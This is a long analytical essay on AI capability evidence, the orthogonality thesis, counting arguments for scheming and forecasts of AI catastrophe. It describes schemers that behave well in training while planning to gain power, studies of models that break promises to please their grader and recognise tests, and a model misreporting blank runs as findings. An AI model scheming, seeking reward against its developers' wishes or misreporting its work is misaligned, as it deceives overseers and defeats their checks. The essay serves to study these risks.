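ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that, between moves, the standard setup keeps only the notes a model chooses to write. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden working and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup and 99.9 per cent on the adapted one. Most of its failures on the standard setup therefore came from losing its working between moves, not from failing to understand the games.

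Other developers' models were still failing at the time. In ARC Prize's table, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in October 2026, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.6 per cent in November. Anyone who had tested only those two models would have seen little sign that a machine could master the games.

The research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 met 82 per cent of the requirements on average, and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65 per cent. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt.

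The previous round, a month earlier, shows the kinds of mistake behind such scores. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a small experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other AI models. Astra set their token limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer, then presented these blanks as a key finding about what the models could do. The comment on the Apple study alleges the same mistake. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but produced a cluttered chart, while a designer's was clean and simple.

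Hong and colleagues stress that work meeting 65 per cent of the requirements still counts as a failed task, because somebody has to find and fix the rest. But they had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. The remaining tasks were therefore selected partly because AI fails them, which makes a score of zero less surprising. The finding shows that these models could not replace Epoch's staff in November 2026. The steep rise in the other scores is a good reason not to apply it far beyond that date.

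### How much a failure proves

A failure is evidence of impossibility only to the extent that success was likely if the thing was possible. Probability theory makes this exact. If something is impossible, every attempt at it fails. A run of failures therefore changes the odds as follows:

new odds that it is impossible = old odds ÷ P(all attempts fail if it is possible)

Suppose ten teams try to build something and, if it is possible, each has an independent 5 per cent chance of succeeding. All ten would then fail with probability 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. If it is impossible, they are certain to fail, so ten failures multiply the odds that it is impossible by 1/0.6, or only about 1.7. Somebody who started at even odds should end up about 63 per cent confident that it is impossible. If each team had had a 50 per cent chance, ten failures would have multiplied the odds by 1,024.

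This calculation assumes that the teams' chances are independent, but teams often share a method. Suppose that, if the thing is possible, the shared method has a 10 per cent chance of suiting it. Each team has a 50 per cent chance of success if the method is suitable and none if it isn't, so each team's overall chance is still 5 per cent. But ten failures multiply the odds that the thing is impossible by only 1.1, and a thousand more would hardly change that, because they would mostly show that the method was wrong. The failures to train deep networks before backpropagation were largely of this sort, and so was the long wait for a matrix multiplication exponent well below 2.37.

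Some of the failures in the Apple study provide no evidence about the models' reasoning ability, because even a perfect reasoner would fail to list 32,767 moves in 64,000 tokens or to get six pairs across the river in a three-seat boat. The failures with eight disks are much more informative about the models Apple tested, since a system that could carry out the method reliably would nearly always have succeeded.

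The same results are weak evidence about what later models could do, and weaker evidence about what the laws of nature allow. Their strength as evidence on each question depends on how likely the 2025 models were to succeed if the answer is yes. Even if some machine could solve every ARC-AGI-3 game, no model in March 2026 had any real chance of doing so. Scores under 1 per cent were therefore almost equally likely whether or not such a machine was possible. Anyone who inferred from them that machines could not learn unfamiliar games was wrong, as GPT-6 Astra showed about six months later.

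Epoch's result is harder to weigh because its significance depends on how the mistakes are distributed. Suppose a model attempts eleven tasks, each with ten requirements, and has an 82 per cent chance of meeting each requirement independently. It would complete a given task about one time in seven, and would fail all eleven about a fifth of the time. Failing all eleven would then be only moderate evidence that the model cannot do such work. However, Hong and colleagues suspect that models meet the easier requirements and keep missing the hard ones. If so, the failures show that the model lacks an ability the tasks require, and giving it more attempts would not help.

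### Explanations that make predictions

A failure supports a stronger conclusion when someone can name the obstacle and predict where else the failure will occur. In Minsky and Papert's parity theorem, the obstacle is that no detector receives input from every point. The theorem implies that every perceptron with this limitation will fail to compute parity, regardless of its training, and it shows a builder what to change.

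Their later explanation for the failure of deep networks was also specific, but it was wrong. In the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, they argued that networks trained by gradual adjustment would not scale up because training would be slow, some weights would become enormous, and networks would get stuck in settings that no small change could improve, even though far better ones existed. These were real problems in small networks, and the prediction was clear enough to test. Engineers now use descendants of the 1986 method to train networks with around a trillion weights.

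Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize similarly predicted that even an AI that solved a game would need many more moves than a person, because it would have to explore more. It tested about 500 members of the public to measure how many moves people take. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize reported that its prediction had not held for frontier models. It still does not regard Astra as generally intelligent, because the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals.

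Shojaee and colleagues' phrase "fundamental barriers" names no mechanism, so it predicts little beyond more failures on larger puzzles. They also suggest that models fail at River Crossing because such puzzles are rare in their training data. This is more useful because it implies that models should also fail at other unfamiliar puzzles, however short. The high scores on ARC-AGI-3, whose games are new to the player, suggest that unfamiliarity is no longer a general obstacle, although developers may have trained their models on similar games.

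Hong and colleagues propose that a lack of clear criteria holds models back, which might explain Epoch's results. They found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on open-ended ones that call for judgement. This fits with developers training models on problems with checkable answers. If the proposal is right, planning research and spotting the important finding should be among the last tasks that models learn to do well. But much of the work in the Remote Labor Index, such as graphic design and animation, also calls for judgement, and the best score there rose about sixteenfold in thirteen months. If a lack of clear criteria holds models back, it has so far slowed their progress on such work without stopping it.

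## Any intelligence with any goal: from possible designs to trained systems

If machines come to do most work better than people, a lot will depend on their goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. He used this claim, the orthogonality thesis, to reject the common reassurance that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right and do it. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Bostrom's examples of possible final goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and making as many paperclips as possible.

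The word "almost" allows for some exceptions. An agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), which defends the thesis at length, also excludes goals so complicated that writing them down would take five planets' worth of material.

"In principle" is vaguer, and the thesis makes a different claim at each grade of possibility:

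- *Logical*: the description of a brilliant agent with a trivial or harmful goal contains no contradiction.
- *Nomological*: the laws of nature allow such an agent.
- *Technological*: people could make one with the training methods they have.

People who worry about AI often believe something further, that ordinary training would probably produce such an agent without anyone intending it.

### What supports each reading

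The logical reading is easy to support. If someone swaps the scores that a chess program gives to winning and losing, the program will try to lose, and it will search just as many moves ahead. AIXI accepts any reward function, so the point extends to every goal that a reward can measure. Bostrom claims little more than this. He says in a footnote that most combinations of goal and intelligence are logically possible, but that giving a superintelligent agent some particular goal might still be hard in practice.

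AIXI can't support the nomological reading, because no computer can run it. Armstrong therefore imagines an agent with AIXI's unlimited resources designing a machine that could exist in our universe and would pursue the agent's own goal. If the design succeeds, the laws of nature allow the machine. But anyone who doubts the thesis will doubt that the design would succeed, so the thought experiment mostly restates the question.

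His argument from oracles is better. An oracle is a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions, including questions about what an action would lead to. Armstrong imagines connecting one to a human-level AI with some strange goal. The AI asks the oracle about each action open to it and picks the one that best serves the goal. Together they form a superintelligent agent with that goal. So anyone who denies that such an agent could exist must hold that oracles can't exist, or that no human-level AI could have the goal. Both positions are hard to defend if the laws of nature allow superintelligence, since predicting the results of actions is part of any planning and people already pursue very strange goals. The argument assumes that the oracle has no aims of its own that would distort its answers.

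Armstrong claims to have made the thesis more likely for agents that people could build, but not to have proved it. He expects real teams to aim for a narrow range of goals, and uses the thesis mainly to warn that intelligence won't guarantee good goals.

Present-day systems provide some direct evidence. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by the safety lab Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party: the grader (the automatic process that scores a model's answers in training), users, or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each copy then followed its own party's preferences. Developers can therefore already give copies of the same starting model different aims, at least at this level of ability.

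Developers can't change a trained network's goal by swapping a score. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, point out that networks usually perform better when trained as a whole than when assembled from separate, reusable parts. A trained network is therefore unlikely to have one part that holds its goal and another that achieves it. Changing its aims takes more training, which may also change its abilities. The chess program illustrates what is logically possible, but it is a poor guide to how trained systems acquire goals.

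### Whether understanding would change an agent's goals

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. Some of them add that nobody can fully understand a moral truth without being moved to act on it. If they are right, according to *The Domain of Orthogonality*, a large share of the combinations that Bostrom allows would be impossible.

Bostrom has several replies. If David Hume was right that beliefs never motivate anyone without a desire, moral knowledge alone would not redirect an agent. Even if moral beliefs can motivate on their own, an agent might have another desire strong enough to override them. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) stresses that Bostrom needs only the possibility of an agent with such overwhelming and stable goals. An agent might also plan brilliantly but lack whatever faculty moral understanding requires. Bostrom borrows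 an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on future Tuesdays. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner.

The reply about a missing faculty has a problem, because a superintelligent agent is supposed to exceed people at nearly all cognitive work, including moral reasoning. The reply about stronger desires avoids this problem. To defeat it, realists would have to show that moral understanding always produces a motive that outweighs all others. People who knowingly do wrong seem to be counterexamples, unless they never fully understood what was wrong.

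Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis but object to its use in the usual argument for AI risk. They reconstruct that argument from two premises, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. In their view, these premises use "intelligence" in different senses. To escape control, a machine needs general intelligence, of the human kind but greater. People with general intelligence can step back from a game of chess and decide that something else matters more. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to reach given goals.

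Müller and Cannon's example is a greatly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. People who warn of AI risk imagine it realising that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, or that it can't win once somebody turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why it would never also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. They call the distinction between the two sorts of thought arbitrary.

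Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program could consider that thought and judge it false. An agent deciding whether to replace its goal has only its current goal to judge by. An AI that wants paperclips will compare goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and will usually keep the one it has.

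An agent can sometimes serve its current goal better by changing it. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy a paperclip-making agent and every paperclip it finds unless the agent adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. In return, it offers a permanent heap of 10^17 paperclips. The agent changes its goal because doing so yields more paperclips. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, therefore distinguish a strong thesis from a weak one. The example challenges the strong thesis, that nearly every combination of intelligence and goal can exist in any environment, but not the weak thesis, that each combination can exist in some environment.

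Häggström's reply works for an agent with one fixed final goal that governs everything it does. He accepts that people may not be like this, and trained networks may not be either. So Müller and Cannon are right that reflection might change the goals of a generally intelligent machine, but they haven't shown that it would improve them. They even say there are arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome ethically, and that a superintelligent being might come to agree, though it might not need to harm anyone.

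*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues from biology that what an animal learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence always comes with values. On this view, stories about paperclips are unrealistic because they separate intelligence from values completely. This is reasonable evidence about how intelligence has arisen so far, but it doesn't show that a brilliant paperclip maker is a contradiction or would violate a law of nature. Moreover, evolution gave each species values that served that species, often at the expense of others.

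Defenders of the thesis sometimes say that critics expect too much of it. Armstrong writes in the online draft of *General purpose intelligence* that his target is the instinctive belief that a smart enough AI would figure out the right morality, and that the paper succeeds if it forces people who believe this to argue for it. The weaker readings are enough for that purpose. A single possible counterexample refutes the claim that intelligence guarantees good goals, as Block's lookup table was meant to refute a definition of intelligence. But it doesn't count against the claim that intelligence makes good goals *likely*, or support the claim that bad goals are likely.

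### Counting goals

Some people argue that an outcome is likely by counting the ways it could happen. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* gives an influential version of this argument. A schemer is an AI that behaves well in training so that people will trust it, while it plans to gain power for some other purpose. Carlsmith argues that an AI without such a plan needs fairly specific goals to score well in training, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well for now will help it reach that goal. On this argument, there are "more" schemers than non-schemers that score well, so other things being equal, we should expect training to select a schemer. Carlsmith puts more weight on a looser version, in which there seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up scheming, so we should take the possibility seriously.

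Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks never learn anything general. They cite an experiment in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 solved problems. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums. A function that gets all 992 problems right can still give any of the 19,999 answers to each of the other pairs. Only one in 19,999 of these functions is right about any particular new pair, and the share that is right about even half of the new pairs is too small for ordinary mathematical software to compute. If training picked among these functions at random, the network would have memorised the 992 answers and failed on almost every other pair instead of learning to add.

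Networks can represent the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained some that were nearly perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones. These networks lay close to the ones that ordinary training finds, yet ordinary training produced one that was 98.5 per cent accurate on new examples.

Counting fails here because it leaves out how likely each outcome is. The quantity that matters is

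P(unintended goal) = Σ p(g), summed over every unintended goal g

where p(g) is the probability that training ends with goal g. The number of goals settles the answer only if every p(g) is the same, and "the same" depends on how one describes the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with a puzzle known as Bertrand's paradox. Draw a straight line at random from one point on a circle to another. How likely is it to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle?

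- If one picks the two end points at random on the circle, the probability is 1/3.
- If one picks a random point along a radius and draws the line through it at right angles to the radius, the probability is 1/2.
- If one picks the line's midpoint at random inside the circle, the probability is 1/4.

Each method treats something different as equally likely, so the question has no answer until somebody specifies how the line is drawn. Likewise, nobody can say how probable a bad goal is without knowing something about how training produces goals.

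### Better ways to count

Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, and others replied to Belrose and Pope in the comments under their essay. They accept that it is wrong to count all functions equally, but say the parody refutes only that method. They would instead count the settings of a network's weights. Far more settings produce a simple function than a complicated one, and addition is much simpler than a list of 100 million arbitrary answers. Counting settings therefore correctly predicts that networks will generalise.

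This rescues counting as a method, but whether it still predicts bad goals depends on how simple each goal is. If there is one intended goal and 1,000 unintended ones, a uniform count gives the intended goal about one chance in 1,000. AIXI instead halves a program's weight for each bit of its length. If goals are weighted the same way, and the intended goal takes 10 bits to describe while each of the others takes 25, the intended goal has a probability of about 97 per cent. But if one of the unintended goals takes only 5 bits, it is 32 times as likely as the intended one. Nobody knows the real lengths, which would depend on the network and on what it had already learned from human writing.

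One critic of *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* argued in the comments that this uncertainty changes little, because almost any probability distribution over goals gives friendly ones a tiny share unless one adds a lot of specific information. The post's author replied that most conceivable DNA sequences for a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse would presumably give it no legs, but a process that selects for legs isn't hard to set up. The critic is probably right about a network with random weights. But training is meant to add specific information, and a language model gets an enormous amount of it from human writing before anyone rewards it for anything, though whether it is the right information remains uncertain.

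One weakness of the parody is that the new addition problems were of the same kind as the training problems, whereas the worry about goals concerns situations unlike any in training. In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, they found that the agent had learned to run to the right, not to collect the coin. Both sides can use this result. Training did produce the wrong goal, but it was a very simple one among all the wrong goals that fitted the original levels, and putting the coin elsewhere in a couple of per cent of the training levels was enough to correct it.

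The remedy worked because the agent scored badly in the new levels if it ran right. A schemer would score well in any level, since it would do whatever the developers rewarded for as long as they were checking. Belrose and Pope put the probability that schemers will arise by themselves at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Their parody can't justify a figure that low, because showing that an argument for scheming is bad doesn't make scheming improbable. They also offer separate evidence. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. That evidence is suggestive, but it comes from networks for which scheming would have served no purpose.

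### What training has produced

Højmark and colleagues looked for one unintended aim, which they call reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model works out what its grader rewards and does that, even where its users or developers want something else. Most of training doesn't reveal this, because the grader usually rewards what the developers want.

To make it visible, they changed what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that values honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The documents covered both the grader and the leadership because a model that wanted to please its developers might otherwise assume that they agreed with the grader.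 The researchers then gave both copies programming tasks that each could finish only by breaking an explicit promise it had made.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. An earlier version broke its promise 40 per cent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24 per cent if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A model that simply followed OpenAI's leadership would have shown the opposite pattern.

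The researchers also tested harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while its choices between the other parties changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, gpt-oss-120b models that had learned to cheat on tests were more sensitive to the grader than the ordinary model, with an average shift of 86 percentage points compared with 33.

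In December, the LessWrong user vigji (2026) reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the effect did not appear in an attempt to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues also limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. The o3 versions they studied lacked the safety training that released models receive, and no one uses them.

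Even so, a random draw from all possible goals would hardly ever produce reward-seeking, the aim of pleasing the grader that the study found. The developers did not want this aim, but training had been rewarding it all along. This suggests that asking what training rewards is a better way to predict goals than counting the possible ones.

Researchers have started to model mathematically how training selects for traits. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring how much each pressure in reinforcement learning makes a trait more or less common. The paper predicts that, with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which reward-seeking can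 start out extremely rare and still become dominant if the training is varied enough.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that each round of training multiplies the weight of a successful strategy by 1.1, and that there are 300 rounds spread evenly over ten environments. A habit that succeeds in only one environment gets 30 rounds, and its weight grows about 17-fold. A strategy that succeeds in all ten gets 300 rounds and grows about 2.6 trillion-fold, so it finishes far ahead even if it began a billion times rarer. If all 300 rounds take place in one environment, both grow equally and the general strategy stays a billion times rarer. (Real training is less favourable to rare strategies, because a model seldom tries them.)

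Variety in training, the remedy for the coin-seeking agent, gets rid of narrow mistakes such as running to the right, but it may therefore favour a more general mistake, doing whatever the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues doubt that still more variety would remove reward-seeking, since a model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward scores as well as one with the goals its developers intended.

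Developers can also train directly for good behaviour, with mixed results. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports experiments on older versions of Anthropic's Claude. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero in a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well. Training on cases that closely resembled the test raised the score on that test but did not improve results in separate audits.

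Lindsey (2026) was less encouraging, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update*, a December post from the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside its models, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had more success with specific faults. They used AI agents to devise training methods against ten faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained for, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The two reports are compatible because Chen and colleagues chose faults that public tests already measure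 well, whereas a model's character affects its behaviour in situations that nobody has listed.

### How far the results reach

In these experiments, training produced models with an aim that their developers did not intend, so people can certainly make models with such aims, by accident as well as on purpose. The percentages don't show how often this would happen with a superintelligent agent, because they come from particular models, and the result did not carry over even between o3 and Olmo 3.

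Good test results are hard to extend for a different reason. If a well-meaning model would pass a safety test 99 per cent of the time and a reward-seeking one would pass it 98 per cent of the time, a pass tells us very little about which kind of model was tested. Højmark and colleagues found models that recognised tests of reward-seeking and chose the users' side because they thought a grader would reward it. More capable models will probably be better at this. They may also reveal less of their reasoning, since Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing its reasoning out. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) could therefore describe most current language models as pretty well aligned and, without contradiction, remain very worried about future ones.

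Explanations of why training favours an aim are a better basis for prediction than scores. If developers keep rewarding whatever satisfies a grader, and models get better at working out what that is, the pressure towards reward-seeking should continue. Whether reward-seeking prevails depends on choices developers haven't made yet, including how they train models and what else they reward. It would matter more as models became more capable than their graders, because a reward-seeking model aims to produce work that looks right to the grader, and the harder the work, the less likely the grader is to notice when it is wrong.

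## Which kind of possibility arguments about AI risk need

Evidence that training can give a model an unintended aim supports some claims about AI risk but is barely relevant to others, because the claims depend on different assumptions about what is possible.

| Kind of claim | Example | What it assumes about possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Refutation | Intelligence does not guarantee good goals | One possible counterexample |
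| Conditional | If anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, disaster follows | Something about what those methods produce, but no date |
| Forecast | AI will have disempowered humanity by 2070 | That people can build such AI by then, and that somebody chooses to |
| Case for precaution | Governments should act now | A probability too high to ignore |

Bostrom used the orthogonality thesis to refute the view that intelligence brings good goals. An agent that is only logically possible, such as AIXI, is enough to refute the claim that good goals follow from the concept of intelligence, but not the claim that the laws of nature connect the two. Carlsmith (2021) points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that Bostrom's thesis is compatible with strong correlations between intelligence and particular goals in practice.

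In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that if anyone builds a superintelligent AI with anything like present methods, everyone will die. This conditional claim needs a premise about what those methods produce and another about what the resulting system could do to people, but not one about when superintelligence will arrive. Evidence that superintelligence is fifty years away, or that current models are poor at research, wouldn't contradict it. Studies of how training shapes a model's aims are much more relevant.

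A long delay would matter in one way, because a laboratory that succeeds in 2070 may not use anything like the methods of 2025. If superintelligence were impossible, the conditional would be true only because there could never be a counterexample. Yudkowsky and Soares also want governments to stop the research worldwide, a demand that needs the further premise that somebody might otherwise succeed.

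A forecast that something will be built depends on there being people who can build it and want to. People may be able to build something but not want to. For example, scientists in China cloned monkeys in 2018, but nobody is known to have cloned a person since, partly because many countries forbid it.

A case for precaution can rest on much weaker evidence than a forecast. Let p be the probability of a disaster, L the loss it would cause, r the share of the risk that some measure would remove, and c the cost of the measure. The measure is worth taking if

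p · r · L > c

If a measure removes a tenth of the risk and costs a thousandth of what the disaster would, it is worth taking when p, the probability of the disaster, exceeds 1 per cent. Two people who put p at 5 and 50 per cent should therefore both support the measure. But if L, the loss from the disaster, is set high enough, almost any p will justify acting, and the same reasoning would justify spending money against every disaster that anyone can describe without contradiction. So precaution needs some evidence for p, which neither a coherent story nor "it may happen, for all I know" provides.

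### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, contains one of the most explicit forecasts of this kind. He estimates the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. The forecast concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans using models of the world, and those models represent fairly accurately the effects of gaining power over people. Such a system need not be a superintelligent agent, because it might excel at only a few kinds of work.

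Carlsmith gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The last column below shows the overall probability if that row's premise were certain and the other probabilities stayed the same.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Total if certain |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 7.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6.4% |
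| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 12.8% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 12.8% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

The total is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5 per cent. Only the premise in the top row is about technological possibility. Setting its probability to 1 raises the total to about 8 per cent, so most of Carlsmith's doubt was about the other premises, especially whether safe systems would be much harder to build than unsafe ones and whether the damage would grow into a complete loss of human power.

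In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10 per cent, without publishing new figures for the separate premises. Greater confidence that people can build such systems could not explain the whole increase. With his other figures unchanged, certainty on that point gives only 8 per cent, and in 2021 he had allowed just a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit the six premises.

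By late 2026 the 65 per cent looked too low. AI systems were proving long-open theorems, and companies were using them as agents that plan and act over many steps. Whether any of them understands power well enough to meet Carlsmith's definition is a matter of judgement, but few people would now put the chance that none will by 2070 at 35 per cent. Updating only this premise gives a final estimate of about 8 per cent.

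The other figures also depend on when the systems arrive. When Carlsmith gave 40 per cent for the difficulty of building safe systems, he took into account how much progress researchers could make in fifty years. If dangerous systems arrive in 2028, researchers will have had only seven of those years, and the damage will have four decades to grow before 2070. Both considerations raise the total.

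Carlsmith also says that his main arguments don't require the systems to arrive in any particular period. Without the deadline, his forecast becomes a conditional. If people can build such systems and have strong incentives to do so, the remaining four figures multiply to about 10 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is close to certain once somebody builds superintelligence. Their conditional is about a more capable kind of system, which explains some of the gap. The rest is a disagreement about what training produces and whether people could correct it in time, which a better estimate of the arrival date wouldn't settle.

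Carlsmith stresses that his numbers are rough. When he replaced his estimates with the lowest and highest he found plausible, the overall probability ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. He also warns that long chains of premises can bias the result. People hesitate to call anything 99 per cent likely, so adding premises tends to lower the overall probability whether or not it adds real doubt. Ten premises at 80 per cent each, for instance, multiply to 11 per cent. As a partial check, he compressed the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. But he had chosen the numbers to be consistent, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

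### From what physics allows to what people build

Carlsmith spends little time on whether the laws of nature permit machines that outthink people. He thinks it very likely that systems without the brain's limits on size and energy could reason much better. The conclusion that people will be able to build such a system also requires a principle connecting nomological possibility with technological possibility. Deutsch and Bostrom have each proposed one.

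In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that the right knowledge would let people achieve anything the laws of nature allow. He reasons, roughly, that if the laws allowed a physical change that nobody could ever bring about, whatever they knew, that failure would be a regularity in nature. Laws of nature explain such regularities, so some law would forbid the change, which contradicts the assumption that the laws allowed it.

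The weak point of Deutsch's principle is the phrase "whatever they knew", which includes knowledge that nobody will ever have. Kalai's compact conversation program, which might exist but be too hard to find, would fit the principle because anyone who had it could run it. The principle assumes the knowledge that Landgrebe and Smith say people cannot get. Deutsch didn't treat the principle as a forecast. In a 2012 essay, he argued that the laws of physics must allow artificial general intelligence, but also that the field had made no progress towards it in six decades.

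Bostrom's principle goes further, because it predicts that people will acquire the knowledge. The principle, as summarized in the EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, is that if scientific and technological development doesn't cease, people will eventually obtain every technological capability that the laws of physics allow. Bostrom states the conjecture in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). He accepts that it would be false if some capability were so difficult to develop that no amount of further effort would be enough.

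The word "eventually" makes the conjecture too weak to support a forecast. Suppose the chance that somebody will build a certain machine is the same every year. An annual chance of 2.1 per cent gives a 65 per cent chance between 2021 and 2070, which is Carlsmith's figure, while an annual chance of 0.02 per cent gives only 1 per cent. Both make success practically certain given unlimited time, so both fit the conjecture. Charles Babbage described a general-purpose mechanical computer in 1837, and engineers first built working general-purpose computers in the 1940s, but the conjecture would have been just as true if they had taken another thousand years.

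### Whether improvement feeds on itself

Forecasts of superintelligence within a few years usually assume that AI systems will speed up the development of better AI systems. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) criticises the most ambitious version of this idea, the claim that self-improving agents will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that this claim needs very strong assumptions about growth, and that its leading philosophical defenders have not supported them.

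David Chalmers, one of those defenders, assumed that more intelligent systems would be proportionately better at designing their successors. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, the hundredth is nearly 14,000 times as intelligent as the starting point. Small changes to this assumption can greatly change the result. If the first gain is 10 per cent but each later gain is nine tenths of the previous one, intelligence never exceeds about 2.7 times its starting level.

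Gains may shrink because good ideas become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated that doubling the density of computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. Gains may also shrink because the slowest step in a process can hold up everything else.

Progress in AI software could accelerate despite diminishing returns, because AI could also increase the amount of research. Suppose that each doubling in the software's efficiency takes k times as much research as the last, but also doubles the amount of research that AI systems do in a month. Each doubling then takes k/2 times as long as the one before. If k is 1.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take 9 and 6.75 months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, so progress would accelerate until it reached some physical or practical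 limit. If k is 3, the doublings take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down.

The assumption that research doubles is also doubtful. AI researchers need chips for their experiments, and better software doesn't create more chips. If research rose only 1.3-fold with each doubling, progress would slow even if k were 1.5.

Nobody has measured these quantities well, so Thorstad is right that defenders of an intelligence explosion need to give more evidence. But his objection is about speed, and machines could still overtake people gradually. Carlsmith's report relies less on rapid self-improvement than some others do.

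### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to fast forecasts for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its largest effects to take decades. Inventing a method takes less time than turning it into useful products, and getting organisations to change how they work takes longest. Factory owners had electric motors for decades before productivity rose much, because they first had to redesign their buildings and the work done in them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor replied to readers who had taken "normal" to mean mundane or predictable.

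The essay also claims that superintelligence is "incoherent as usually conceptualized", as quoted in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply from 2026. Like Majumdar's argument about definitions, this is a claim about logical possibility. It needs its own support, because evidence about speed, such as the slow spread of electricity, can't show whether the description of a superintelligent agent makes sense.

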